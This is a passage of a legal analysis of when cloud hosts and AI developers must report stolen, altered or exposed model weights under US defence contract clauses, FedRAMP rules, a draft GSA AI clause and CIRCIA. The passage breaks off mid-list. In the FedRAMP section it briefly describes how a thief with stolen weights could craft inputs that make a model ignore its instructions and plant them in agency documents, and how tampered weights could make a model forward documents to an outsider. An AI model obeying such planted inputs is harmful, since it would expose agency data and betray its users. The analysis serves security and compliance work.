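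The safeguarding clause probably also applies to a host that keeps covered defense information on the same service, which would give the host a firmer deadline of 72 hours. A host might infer that the cloud clause governs reporting instead, because the safeguarding clause refers government clouds to it for their security requirements. In 2016 a commenter asked the Department of Defense to make data in a cloud subject only to the cloud clause, but the department did not do so. In answer to a related comment, it explained that incident reporting is separate from a contractor's security obligations and is required whenever an incident occurs on a covered system.

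Cloud companies also wanted to report less. One proposed that hosts report only when someone had disclosed customer data, or when the host reasonably suspected that someone had. Another pointed out that hosts often promise not to look at customers' data, so only the customer can tell whether an incident matters. It suggested that the host inform the customer and let the customer decide whether to report.

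The department rejected both proposals. It reasoned that any incident on shared infrastructure can harm its data or undermine the host's security accreditation, so the host must report it. The department accepted that hosts might have to change their commercial terms to allow this. A host must therefore report an incident even if it has promised its developers confidentiality. Similarly, the department said that a company renting out bare machines must treat any breach as a cyber incident if it is the prime contractor (the company that contracts directly with the department) and cannot see what its customers store.

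These answers are ten years old and were written with reference to ordinary data, but the reasoning fits weights well. If an intruder can copy a file of several terabytes from a government region, the region's defences have failed, whatever the file contains.

### Which company has to report

A company's duties under the clauses depend on its place in the chain of contracts, and a developer or host may have a different place in each deal.

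| Arrangement | Safeguarding clause | Cloud clause |
|---|---|---|
| The host sells the service to the department | Binds the host if the system handles covered defense information | Binds the host |
| The developer sells the service and rents the host's cloud to run it | Binds the developer, and also the host if its work involves covered defense information | Binds both |
| The host sells the service and the developer supplies the weights | Binds the host, and the developer only if its own work involves such information | Binds the host, and the developer if its subcontract may involve cloud services |
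| A defence contractor uses the host's cloud for its own work | Binds the contractor, which must make the host follow the reporting steps | Normally does not apply |

When the developer is the prime contractor, it must put the cloud clause into every subcontract that involves or may involve cloud services, so the host is bound too. Paragraph (m) of the safeguarding clause requires a contractor to pass that clause on when the subcontractor's work will involve covered defense information or operationally critical support.

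A host in this position reports directly to the department. Under the safeguarding clause, it must then give the developer the number the department assigns to its report, as soon as practicable. According to the Department of Defense, the two companies decide between themselves what else the host must share. The developer must also report, within 72 hours of its own discovery. The clause doesn't address whether the host's knowledge counts as the developer's. If it does count, a host that is slow to notify the developer could put the developer in breach before it learns of the incident.

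The developer's duties change when the host is the prime contractor and the developer only supplies weights. A developer that licenses a stock model, and can see neither the prompts nor the account where the model runs, probably does no work that involves covered defense information, in which case the host need not pass on the safeguarding clause. The words "may involve" make the cloud clause broader, and a cautious host would probably include it. The developer would still have little to report, because it relies on the host to learn of an intrusion. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the department's controlled data, its work does involve covered defense information, and it must also protect and report on its own systems.

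In the last arrangement, a contractor uses a hosted model for its own work on a defence contract, and nobody runs a service for the department. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, might use one to search controlled drawings. Paragraph (b)(2)(ii)(D) of the safeguarding clause lets the manufacturer use an outside cloud provider if it ensures that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the government's programme for certifying cloud services. The manufacturer must also ensure that the provider complies with paragraphs (c) to (g), which contain the steps from the initial review to the damage assessment.

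The department said that the provider must itself meet the requirements in paragraphs (c) to (g), rejecting one commenter's assumption that the provider could comply by telling the contractor, which would then report to the department. The department also confirmed that the flow-down paragraph does not apply to such a provider.

As a result, the manufacturer may learn less than a prime contractor would. The duty to pass on the report number is in the flow-down paragraph, which does not bind an outside cloud provider. A host could report a theft to the department on time without telling the manufacturer, and still comply with paragraphs (c) to (g). The manufacturer can prevent this only by requiring notice in its own agreement with the host.

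### The exception for off-the-shelf products

Contracting officers leave the safeguarding clause out of contracts that are solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. Other commercial products and services get no such exemption, as the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) makes explicit. (The Defense Department has issued its documents under that name since 2025.)

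Access to a hosted AI model probably doesn't count as an off-the-shelf item, even if the department buys exactly what everyone else buys. The general federal definition covers items of supply, meaning goods, that a company sells in substantial quantities and offers to the government without modification, and hosted access is a service. A packaged model that the department installs on its own machines might qualify. A contract that adds fine-tuning or technical support would not be solely for off-the-shelf items.

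Even if the exception freed a host from the 72-hour deadline, the host would still have to report under the cloud clause. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* directs contracting officers to put that clause into contracts for information technology services, and it makes no exception for off-the-shelf items.

### Who hears about the theft

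Neither clause requires the host to tell the company that owns the weights. The closest duty, which the cloud clause lacks, requires a subcontractor to give the report number to the company that hired it. This helps a developer that is the prime contractor. When the host is the prime contractor, the developer is below it in the contracting chain or outside the chain, and the host doesn't have to pass the number down. The cloud clause does require prompt notice to the contracting officer when a third party, such as a court or another agency, requests access to government data, but this requirement doesn't cover theft.

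The department's Cyber Crime Center emails the report to the contracting officers for the contracts that the host listed. Those officers notify the offices that use the service, according to the procedures that the Department of War issued with its Part 39 rules. The owner of a stolen file is not included in this process unless it also holds one of the contracts.

The department may choose to tell the owner. Paragraphs (h) to (j) of the safeguarding clause govern how it handles a contractor's sensitive information, including trade secrets. It may release this information outside the department to people whose missions the information may affect and to people who could help to diagnose, detect or mitigate an incident. It may also share the information with criminal or counterintelligence investigators, with other defence companies for national security purposes, and with support contractors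 under restrictions. The department may use the incident report for any other lawful government purpose as well, because the clause treats the report as information created for the department.

A developer whose weights have been stolen easily fits this list, because it knows the model better than anyone and can check whether the same intruder has reached its other hosts. But the paragraphs permit disclosure without requiring it. The department must also try to leave out proprietary details that a recipient does not need, so the developer could get only a vague warning. The cloud clause has no equivalent paragraphs, so if it is the only clause in the contract, the department would need another source of authority to share the report.

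### What the 2026 overhaul changed

The government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025, and readers looking up the defence clauses in late 2026 will find two sets of references to them. The department made its changes through class deviations, instructions that contracting officers must follow in place of the published regulations. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists the most relevant one here, 2026-O0025, under 18 December 2025.

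That deviation moved the policy behind the safeguarding clause from Subpart 204.73 to section 240.370. MSLaw's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that the clause kept its number and that contractors must still report cyber incidents under it. The first revision, dated 29 June 2026, reprints the clause with the same trigger and 72-hour deadline. Two small edits are visible: the clause now names Revision 2 of the federal security standard that contractors must follow, and it takes its definitions of technical data and software from clause 252.227-7989 instead of 252.227-7013. The cloud clause stayed in Part 239 with its text unchanged.

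Most of the later news about this deviation concerned the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking contractors' security. In July 2026 the Department of War issued a second revision of the deviation, which suspended the programme's next phase, due that November. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that a memo of 3 September made the pause on outside assessments binding, and Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* identifies that memo as the third revision. Suspending the assessments does not suspend incident reports, and the July revision still requires baseline compliance with the security standard under the safeguarding clause, though a contractor could easily mistake the suspension for a wider relaxation.

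These arrangements are provisional. In December 2025, *DoW Rollout of RFO Class Deviations* (Tenaglia, 2025) announced that the department would propose formal rules for public comment during 2026. MSLaw expects that process to take a few years and contracts to contain a mix of old and new clauses in the meantime. A host should therefore check its own contract to determine its duty.

### Classified systems

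The safeguarding clause does not apply to classified systems. The department added the word "unclassified" to the definition of a covered system in 2016, after a commenter asked whether the clause covered controlled information on a classified network. Contractors cleared to hold classified information follow the National Industrial Security Program, which the 2026 deviation does not change. The program's reporting rules are in section 117.8 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Sections 391 and 393 of Title 10 of the United States Code separately require certain contractors to report network penetrations. According to the Department of Defense, contractors must also give the department access to equipment or information so it can find out whether an intruder took departmental information. That inquiry does not necessarily cover a developer's stock weights. For a host that runs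 a model on a classified network, the reporting deadline depends on these rules and its contract, and may not be 72 hours.

### Variants B and C

In Variant B, a thief copies stock weights from a system where the Defense Department also keeps CUI. If the host sells the service directly to the department under a contract that contains both clauses, the safeguarding clause applies because the system holds covered defense information. The host sees the copying on Monday at 09:00, so on the safest reading it has until Thursday at 09:00 to report. If the clock started when the host confirmed the theft, the deadline would be Friday at 15:00, but relying on that later deadline would be unwise given the department's answer about reporting whatever is available.

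The host must report even though it has seen no sign that the intruder accessed prompts or outputs. It must also review the affected machines and accounts to check whether that happened. If it files on Thursday, it must preserve the images for the next 90 days.

The host also tells the developer on Thursday at 09:00, when the host's own report is due, although neither clause required it to tell the developer. If the developer were the prime contractor, the notice would start the developer's own 72-hour reporting period. Its report would be due on Sunday at 09:00 because the clause has no exception for weekends.

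If the same system held no CUI, the safeguarding clause would not apply. The host would still have to report under the cloud clause, but that clause sets no specific deadline.

If the agency in Variant C belongs to the Defense Department, and the weights fine-tuned on its controlled data count as covered defense information, the safeguarding clause applies to the host's system even if it stores nothing else that is controlled. The host then has until Thursday at 09:00 to report.

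The host usually doesn't need to wait for tests to settle whether the weights count. People who fine-tune a model on controlled documents are likely to include similar documents in their prompts, and those prompts make the system a covered one whatever the status of the weights. The host can report by Thursday and send the test results in a follow-on report. The results will affect how the department assesses the damage.

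The status of the weights would matter more if the fine-tuned file were stored on a system with no other controlled information. If the weights are not controlled either, only the cloud clause applies, and the host must report but has no fixed deadline in hours. If the agency is civilian, neither clause applies.

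## What must be reported when the customer is a civilian agency?

When a civilian agency uses a hosted model, the host's main reporting duty comes from the service's FedRAMP certification. As of December 2026, hosts follow one of two sets of FedRAMP incident rules. The older set requires a host to report a theft of stock weights within an hour, but the 2026 rules may not require a report, because they cover only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the agencies' own data.

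### The older one-hour rule

The older procedure, FedRAMP's *Incident Communication*, uses the definition of an incident in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs the security of agencies' information. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. A violation of law or security policy also counts, as does an imminent threat of one.

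The provider must report any suspected or confirmed incident that causes a potential or confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability to the "assets or services" of its offering. It must report within one hour of its main security team or IT department identifying the incident. It must notify FedRAMP, each agency's contacts, and any customers that the incident affects or may affect. It must also notify CISA, the US cyber security agency, if the incident may have involved a method of attack on CISA's list. It then sends daily updates until it has recovered, followed by a final report on the cause and the response.

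Copying stock weights fits this trigger well, because the weight file is an asset of the service and is no longer confidential once a thief has it. The model is most of the service, so it would be a strained reading of "assets" for a host to argue that it provides agencies with access to the model, not the file, and that their access continues as before. The older rule also covers an intruder who alters or deletes the weights. It even covers a misconfiguration that leaves the file open to the internet, because a potential loss is enough.

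The one-hour rule was weaker in practice than on paper. In April 2026, FedRAMP proposed replacing it in *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, acknowledging that the older procedures were broad and often unclear, that compliance and enforcement had been inconsistent, and that most certified providers rarely notified FedRAMP of an incident. An agency that relied on the rule to learn of stolen weights might well not have been told about the theft.

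The broad trigger also applies mainly to Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two types of certification. Rev5 relies mostly on documented security plans, while the newer type, 20x, relies mostly on measured results. Services in the 20x pilot followed their own version of FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures*, which had the same one-hour deadline. But FedRAMP says its definition of an incident had until then covered only events that affected federal customer data, so the pilot rules probably excluded the theft of stock weights even before the 2026 rules did.

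### The trigger in the 2026 rules

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. The part on incidents, *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, still requires a provider to evaluate every incident promptly. The provider has to report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Otherwise, the process ends after the evaluation.

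The word "likely" replaced "potential", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) points out that providers no longer need to report the mere potential for a loss. Loss of availability also no longer triggers a report. If an intruder deleted the stock weights and took the service offline, the provider would tell its customers about the outage under a separate set of rules, but the outage alone would not be a reportable incident.

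The answer then depends on what counts as federal customer data. FedRAMP (2026) defines it as the electronic information, content and materials that an agency or its authorised users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to a cloud service. The definition excludes account information, analytics, telemetry and similar metadata that the provider generates. A note adds that the term covers only data that agencies own, though a contract may require the provider to protect more.

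**Stock weights** normally fall outside this definition because the developer supplies them to the host, and the agency neither uploads nor owns them. It is less clear whether the definition covers a copy of a model that the agency brings to the host itself. The file meets the main definition because the agency uploaded it, but if the agency only licensed the model from a developer, the note about ownership suggests that the file does not qualify. If the agency uploaded a model that anyone can download, copying it would not breach confidentiality, though an intruder could still damage its integrity by altering it.

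The case for reporting is stronger for **fine-tuned weights**. The records that an agency uploads for fine-tuning are plainly federal customer data. If the resulting model can reproduce them, copying the weights affects the records' confidentiality, whether or not the weights themselves count as federal customer data.

The file may also qualify in its own right. If an agency's staff fine-tune a model through the service and keep the result in the agency's account, the agency "stores" the file there in the ordinary sense of the word. A host could argue that its own machines generated the weights, but the exclusion for provider-generated material covers metadata about the service, and a custom model is not metadata. Ownership would probably settle the question, so the contract should state who owns the fine-tuned file.

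Whether **tampered weights** must be reported depends on what the model does with the agency's information. Altering a stock file does not by itself alter anything the agency supplied. But if the agency uses the model to update benefit records, and an intruder changes the weights so that the model enters wrong amounts, the tampering affects the integrity of those records. Tampering might also affect confidentiality, for example if it causes a model with email access to forward documents to an outsider. The case for reporting is weaker if the model only answers general questions and nobody stores the answers. Under the older rule, a loss of integrity in the model was enough to require a report, regardless of how the agency used the model.

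The 2026 trigger does not require reporting a misconfiguration that makes stock weights accessible to outsiders, either. FedRAMP's definitions treat misconfigurations as vulnerabilities, which have their own rules.

### A theft that only the older rule catches

Suppose an intruder steals the credentials for the storage account that holds a host's stock weights and copies them. The logs show that the credentials could not open any agency's account. Under the older rule, the host must tell FedRAMP and the agencies within an hour. Under the 2026 rules, the host finishes its evaluation, finds no likely effect on federal customer data, and closes the matter without telling anyone in government.

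The agencies may still have reason to want to know about the theft, because an intruder who has the weights can search in private for inputs that make the model ignore its instructions, and then hide those inputs in documents that an agency will give to the hosted copy. Calling the theft "likely to affect" the agency's data for this reason seems too broad, though a lawyer for an agency could argue for it. The later attack would be a separate incident, and by the same logic a host would have to report every theft of source code. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) also explained that the new rules reduce the scope of reporting overall.

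FedRAMP had intended to focus on meaningful incidents that an agency would not otherwise know about. A theft of stock weights is such an incident, at least for an agency that depends on the model, since the agency could not see the copying. The rules leave it out because FedRAMP designed them to protect agencies' data. FedRAMP wrote that they were not meant to provide wider intelligence about incidents that might affect national security.

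Whether a host must report will often depend on its evidence. If its logs are sparse, it has to judge whether there is "a reasonable degree of probability" that the intruder reached agency data, which is FedRAMP's definition of "likely". The 2026 rules tell providers to assume the worst about an unknown effect, but only when they rate an incident, and the rating matters only if the incident is reportable. A host with poor records could therefore decide in good faith that it has nothing to report.

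### When the reporting clock starts

The older one-hour deadline starts when the provider's staff identify an actual or suspected incident. Under the 2026 rules, the deadline starts only when the provider has finished its evaluation, meaning that it has found the incident reportable and, if it chooses to, rated the impact.

FedRAMP accepted that this point may come hours or even days after the provider first detects the incident. It even said that a provider that regularly waits days before evaluating incidents would not violate the procedures, though its customers might well reconsider using it. That is hard to reconcile with the rule, which requires a prompt evaluation and defines "promptly" as without unnecessary delay. A host can defend taking a day to establish whether an intruder reached prompts, but it would find it much harder to defend letting a week pass without investigating.

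The first report must include a timeline, as far as the host knows it, with the time of detection and the time the evaluation ended. An agency can therefore see how long the host took between the two, but only if the host decides to report.

### Rating the impact

Under the 2026 rules, a provider may rate a reportable incident from N1 to N5 by its likely effect on agencies. FedRAMP calls this the Potential Agency Impact N-rating, or PAIN. A provider that does not rate an incident must treat it as N5, the most serious level.

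The ratings rest on four kinds of effect, which FedRAMP defines by how far an incident interrupts the service or compromises data. For a theft, only the data matters:

- A minimal effect is one that only some users notice, such as slower performance.
- A narrow effect compromises an extremely limited amount and type of federal customer data.
- A disruptive effect compromises large amounts or many types of it.
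- A debilitating effect compromises most of it. A provider that doesn't know the effect must assume this level until it can show otherwise.

The deadline for the first report depends on the rating and on the service's certification class. Classes B, C and D were formerly called Low, Moderate and High, respectively. Class A is a new transitional class, for which the first deadlines are recommendations.

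| Rating | Likely effect | Classes A and B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Minimal, on one or more agencies | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 hour |
| N2 | Narrow, on one or more agencies | 1 business day | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| N3 | Disruptive, on one agency | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| N4 | Debilitating on one agency, or disruptive on several | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
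| N5 | Debilitating, on several agencies | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

The provider must send updates until it has resolved the incident. For a Class D service rated N3 or above, updates are due every three hours, and the final report is due within three hours of recovery. A Class B provider has one business day between updates and three business days for the final report.

For example, suppose a Class C host stores a model that one agency fine-tuned on 5,000 case files, along with two million of the agency's other documents. A thief copies only the fine-tuned weights. Before the theft, the agency had tested the model and found that it could reproduce passages from about 40 of the files. The host can reasonably describe 40 files of one type as an extremely limited amount and type of data. That is a narrow effect, so the rating is N2 and the first report is due within 24 hours of the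 evaluation.

If nobody had run that test, the host would not know how much the thief could recover. It would have to assume a debilitating effect on the agency, which means a rating of N4 and a one-hour deadline. If the host skipped the rating, the incident would default to N5, which has the same deadline. Rating an incident therefore gives a Class C host more time only if the result is N2 or lower, and for fine-tuned weights that usually requires a test before the theft.

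Because N5 is the default rating, an unrated leak of a single paragraph carries the same label as the kind of event FedRAMP compared to a hundred-year flood. FedRAMP chose the default so that providers could run one automated process with one deadline. An agency that receives an N5 report should therefore check whether the host estimated the rating or left it at the default.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

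The changeover dates depend on the type of certification. Any certified provider has been free to adopt the new incident rules since 4 July 2026.

| Certification | Required for new applicants | Required for existing services | End of the grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027 |
| Rev5 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

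An existing provider that misses the January date must follow a corrective plan during the grace period. If it has still not adopted the rules when that period ends, it loses its certification. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* rules out extensions. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines* gives the same dates for Rev5 as the incident rules do.

Most large government cloud regions are probably still under Rev5. FedRAMP (2026) did not announce the first full 20x certification at Class C until 2 November, and in October it was still consulting on a pilot for Class D. So in December 2026 a Class D host almost certainly holds a Rev5 certification, and the one-hour rule applies to it unless it has adopted the new rules early. An agency can't tell from the host's class alone which rules apply, so it has to ask the host.

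FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, but it says in *What's Changing in 2026* that it expects existing certifications to last until at least the end of 2028. The narrower trigger will apply to these services long before then. FedRAMP has kept amending the 2026 rules since June, but its *Changelog* (2026), which runs to 1 December, lists no change to the trigger.

### Who reports, and who hears

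The provider responsible for the certified service must report the incident. On a service like Amazon Bedrock, that provider is the host. A developer that holds its own certification for a service it runs on rented machines must report incidents that affect its federal customers. If the host's cloud service is certified separately, each company must evaluate the incident for its own service.

Under the 2026 rules, the provider must notify "all affected parties", which FedRAMP defines as federal entities whose interests the incident directly affects or is likely to directly affect. These always include FedRAMP, which takes reports by email, and the directly affected agencies, which set their own reporting procedures. Providers were also supposed to post an update in an online repository for certification records, but FedRAMP marked that step as optional in November.

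The host does not have to tell a developer about an exposure, because a developer is not a federal entity. The older procedure required notice to affected customers, including other FedRAMP-authorised cloud companies. A developer that rented the host's certified cloud to run its own authorised service was therefore entitled to notice within an hour. A developer that only supplied weights for the host to sell was not a customer and had no right to notice.

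The main check on a host that reports too little is FedRAMP's required periodic review of how providers apply the rules, which includes providers that have filed no reports. If a provider is unaware of the rules or lacks proper procedures, FedRAMP asks for a corrective plan and allows three months, after which it may revoke the certification. Such a review might not uncover a poor evaluation until months after a theft, too late to serve as a warning.

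### What the agency must then do

Providers used to report many incidents to CISA themselves. The April proposal would have kept a version of that duty, but FedRAMP dropped it in June and now expects each affected agency to inform CISA. FedRAMP reasoned that a host can't know what its customers' data means. For example, an intruder might take every file an agency has stored, and only the agency might know that they were all copies of public documents.

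This reasoning suits documents better than weights. An agency knows more than the host about the sensitivity of its own files, but it knows less than the host or the developer about what a thief can do with a model. The change also makes notice to CISA depend on the FedRAMP trigger. If a theft of stock weights is not reportable, the agency hears nothing from the host under these rules and has nothing to pass on to CISA. Some providers may still have to notify CISA directly under older contracts.

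FISMA separately requires an agency to notify congressional committees of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. Government guidance reserves that label for the most harmful events, such as those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or the economy. An agency could rarely call the exposure of a supplier's stock weights a major incident, but it might if someone stole a model that could reproduce sensitive investigative files.

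### The proposed clause on controlled information

A proposed change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide procurement rules, would require contractors to report incidents involving controlled unclassified information (CUI). The June 2026 version would give them 72 hours to do so.

This duty would normally not cover stock weights, but it might cover weights fine-tuned on controlled records. The defence safeguarding clause is broader, because whether it is triggered depends on which system the intruder enters.

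A FedRAMP-certified host would usually have to report a loss of agency data well within 72 hours. The new duty would matter more for a contractor outside FedRAMP, such as a consultancy that uses its own machines to fine-tune a model for an agency.

The clause was not yet in force on 3 August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) listed CUI reporting among the duties contractors would soon face. A contractor owes no report under the proposal until the government issues a final rule and its contract includes the clause.

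### GSA's clause on language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, has drafted a clause for AI, 552.239-7001, that deals mainly with government data. It restricts who may see the data, bars contractors from training models on it for their own purposes, and requires them to delete it when the contract ends. But its paragraph on incidents could also require a report when a thief takes only the model.

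The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It would require the contractor or its service provider to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering "any confirmed or suspected incident", to complete CISA's reporting form and to send daily updates. It uses FISMA's definition of an incident, which covers any information and any information system. The sentence that creates the reporting duty does not limit it to government data, so the theft of standard model weights from the system that serves the contract would have to be reported.

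GSA's June revision narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. It also excluded models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and models whose role in the contract is incidental. The revision kept the 72-hour deadline and the recipients but changed the wording of the trigger, although *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the duty as unchanged. As quoted by the Coalition, the June paragraph drops "confirmed or suspected" and covers an incident "affecting any contractors, including Third-party entities, handling Government Data".

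Read literally, the words about government data cover any incident that affects a company that handles such data, whatever the intruder takes. A host processes the agency's prompts, so a theft of stock weights from the host would count. On a narrower reading, the incident must affect the company's handling of the data, so a theft of weights alone would not count.

The literal reading is better because GSA kept FISMA's broad definition and used a different phrase, an incident "involving Government Data", where it wanted a narrower duty. Both drafts use that phrase in the requirement to preserve logs and forensic images for 90 days. A host that lost only stock weights would therefore have to report the theft, but this clause would not require it to preserve the logs and images.

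A developer that cannot see the agency's prompts does not handle government data, so under the literal reading, the June paragraph would not require a report if a thief copied the same weights from the developer's own offices. The Coalition complained that the paragraph does not define an AI-specific incident and asked GSA to add that category. A definition that named the weights would resolve the doubt about the host and could require the developer to report as well.

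#### Fine-tuned models in the clause

The March draft defines a model fine-tuned for the government as a "custom development", gives the government ownership of it, and requires the contractor to treat it as the government's confidential information. The June draft keeps these protections. If GSA adopted them, an agency that used the clause could argue much more strongly that its fine-tuned weights are federal customer data under FedRAMP's rules, because it would own them.

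The contractor keeps the underlying base model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, also report that the June draft excuses contractors from disclosing proprietary weights to the government. That provision protects the developer's secrets from its customer but does not excuse anyone from reporting a theft.

#### How the duty would reach the host

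The June draft has separate flow-down clauses for companies that develop, operate, integrate or provide a language model. A company that contracts with GSA would have to pass the relevant terms on to those companies or obtain statements that they comply. According to Letson and colleagues, the contractor would also have 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of any known failure by one of them. A contractor that discovered that a host it hired had concealed a theft from it would have to report the host's failure.

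This may be hard to achieve. Pullin and colleagues note that some AI companies in the chain may not know that they support a federal contract, and the Coalition argues that contractors can't force large model providers to change their standard terms.

#### Whether FedRAMP's narrower rule would prevail

Under the June draft, FedRAMP's incident procedures take priority over conflicting contract requirements if the system must have FedRAMP authorisation. A host might argue that this frees it from reporting stolen stock weights, because the 2026 FedRAMP rules do not require a report.

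The argument is weak because the two sets of rules do not conflict. A host can follow both by reporting to the contracting officer something that it need not report to FedRAMP. FedRAMP explained that it had coined the term "FedRAMP reportable incident" to separate its own requirements from reports required by other laws or agreements. The priority rule would matter more for deadlines. A Class D host with a serious leak of agency data could not rely on the GSA clause to wait 72 hours when FedRAMP allows it 15 minutes.

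The two sets of rules also differ on who completes CISA's form. GSA's drafts require the contractor to do it, while FedRAMP now leaves it to agencies. A host could again comply with both by filing the form, though CISA would then receive the reports that FedRAMP considered unhelpful.

#### Where the clause stands

Neither the March draft nor the June draft is a final rule. GSA deferred the clause after the first round of comments and published the revised text on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. GSA described the revised text as a draft for feedback before any further action, such as a formal rulemaking or a deviation from the existing rules, though law firms commonly call it a proposed rule. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to existing contracts through a mass modification. Such a modification could bind a host without a new sale, so a host should check its contract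 for the clause.

### Variants A and C

In Variant A, a thief copies stock weights that serve a civilian agency. If the host follows the older FedRAMP procedure and its security team spotted the copying on Monday at 09:00, its report is due at 10:00 that day. The host can't wait for Tuesday's confirmation, because the older rule covers suspected incidents. The agency should hear about the copying almost three days before the host tells the developer.

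If the host has adopted the 2026 rules, it must promptly evaluate the incident. The intruder did not access any prompts or outputs, and the agency did not supply the weights, so the host can close its evaluation without reporting to FedRAMP or the agency. The proposed CUI clause would not change this, because stock weights are probably not CUI.

The GSA clause would require the host to notify the contracting officer by Thursday at 09:00 if the June text entered the contract unaltered and the literal reading prevailed. FISMA's definition of an incident includes imminent threats, so the 72 hours would probably run from Monday's first sign of copying, not from the confirmation.

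In Variant C, the thief takes weights fine-tuned on the agency's controlled data. The older FedRAMP deadline is still Monday at 10:00. Under the 2026 rules, the host must decide whether the theft is likely to affect the confidentiality of the agency's records. The host may not know what the model learned, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the agency. Asking would alert the agency before any formal deadline had begun to run.

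Suppose the host completes its evaluation at 15:00, finds the incident reportable and still can't tell how much the thief could recover. It must assume a debilitating effect on one agency and rate the incident N4. A Class C host would have until 16:00 to report, and a Class D host until 15:15. If the weights count as CUI, the proposed acquisition rule would also require a report, but its 72-hour deadline would fall well after the FedRAMP deadline.

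## Will the critical infrastructure reporting law cover stolen weights?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, whether or not they have a government contract. No company has to report under it yet, because its duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and that rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. If the final rule resembles the version CISA proposed in 2024, most hosts will have to report a theft of weights, including stock weights. The developer may have to report too, but that is less certain.

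### What the statute fixes and what it leaves open

Section 681b of Title 6 of the U.S. Code sets two deadlines for reporting to CISA. A covered entity (an organisation subject to the rule) must report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and CISA can't shorten that deadline. If the organisation pays a ransom after a ransomware attack, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack itself was too minor to report. The organisation must also send prompt updates until it tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident.

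Congress left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents the law covers, and when the duties begin, but it set some limits. A covered entity must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and a covered incident must cause a minimum level of harm. CISA can raise that minimum but can't lower it.

The final rule is late. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and had 18 months under the statute to finalize it, so the deadline passed in October 2025. In July 2026, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target of September. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), and it was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). White House review can take up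 to 90 days, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), so it could last until 30 December. Until CISA publishes the final text, the 2024 proposal is the best guide to what the rule will require.

### Would the rule cover the host and the developer?

CISA's proposed *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would make an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector a covered entity if it is large enough or meets one of several sector-specific criteria.

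CISA decides who belongs to a sector using plans that industry and government wrote together around 2015, before companies sold access to large language models. It reads these plans broadly and expects the overwhelming majority of organisations to fall within at least one sector. It gives law firms, advertising firms and think tanks as examples of organisations outside every sector. A developer that sells software services to other businesses would struggle to show that it is outside the information technology sector.

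The size test covers any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's limit for its industry, which is set in either employees or annual revenue. The large cloud companies and leading AI developers are well above any such limit.

A smaller company could still qualify under the criteria for information technology, one of which covers any company that "knowingly provides or supports" hardware, software, systems or services for the federal government. A host or developer that sells a model directly to an agency clearly meets this criterion. A small developer that only licenses weights to a host probably meets it too, if it knows that the host offers the model in a government region. If the developer does not know that an agency uses its model, it does not meet the criterion.

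Another criterion covers companies that sell or maintain software with privileged access to computers or networks, or software that depends directly on such a component. A developer might meet this criterion by selling an agent that administers its customers' machines, although a weight file has no privileges of its own. A separate criterion covers any contractor that must report cyber incidents under the defence safeguarding clause.

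Under the proposed text, a small developer would not become a covered entity merely because its weights were valuable. CISA did mention that a company could be covered because it holds sensitive intellectual property whose compromise would seriously harm national or economic security, which describes the weights of a leading model well. But CISA was explaining how it weighed the factors in the statute, and the proposed text contains no such criterion.

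Fein and colleagues note that the rule's reach outside the United States is unclear. If an American host stores a foreign developer's weights, the host might be the only one with a duty to report.

### Does copying a file count when the service keeps running?

Under CISA's proposal, a covered entity must report a cyber incident that leads to any one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information system or network
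- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services
- unauthorised access to its system or network, or to non-public information in it, through a compromised cloud provider, a similar outside provider or the supply chain

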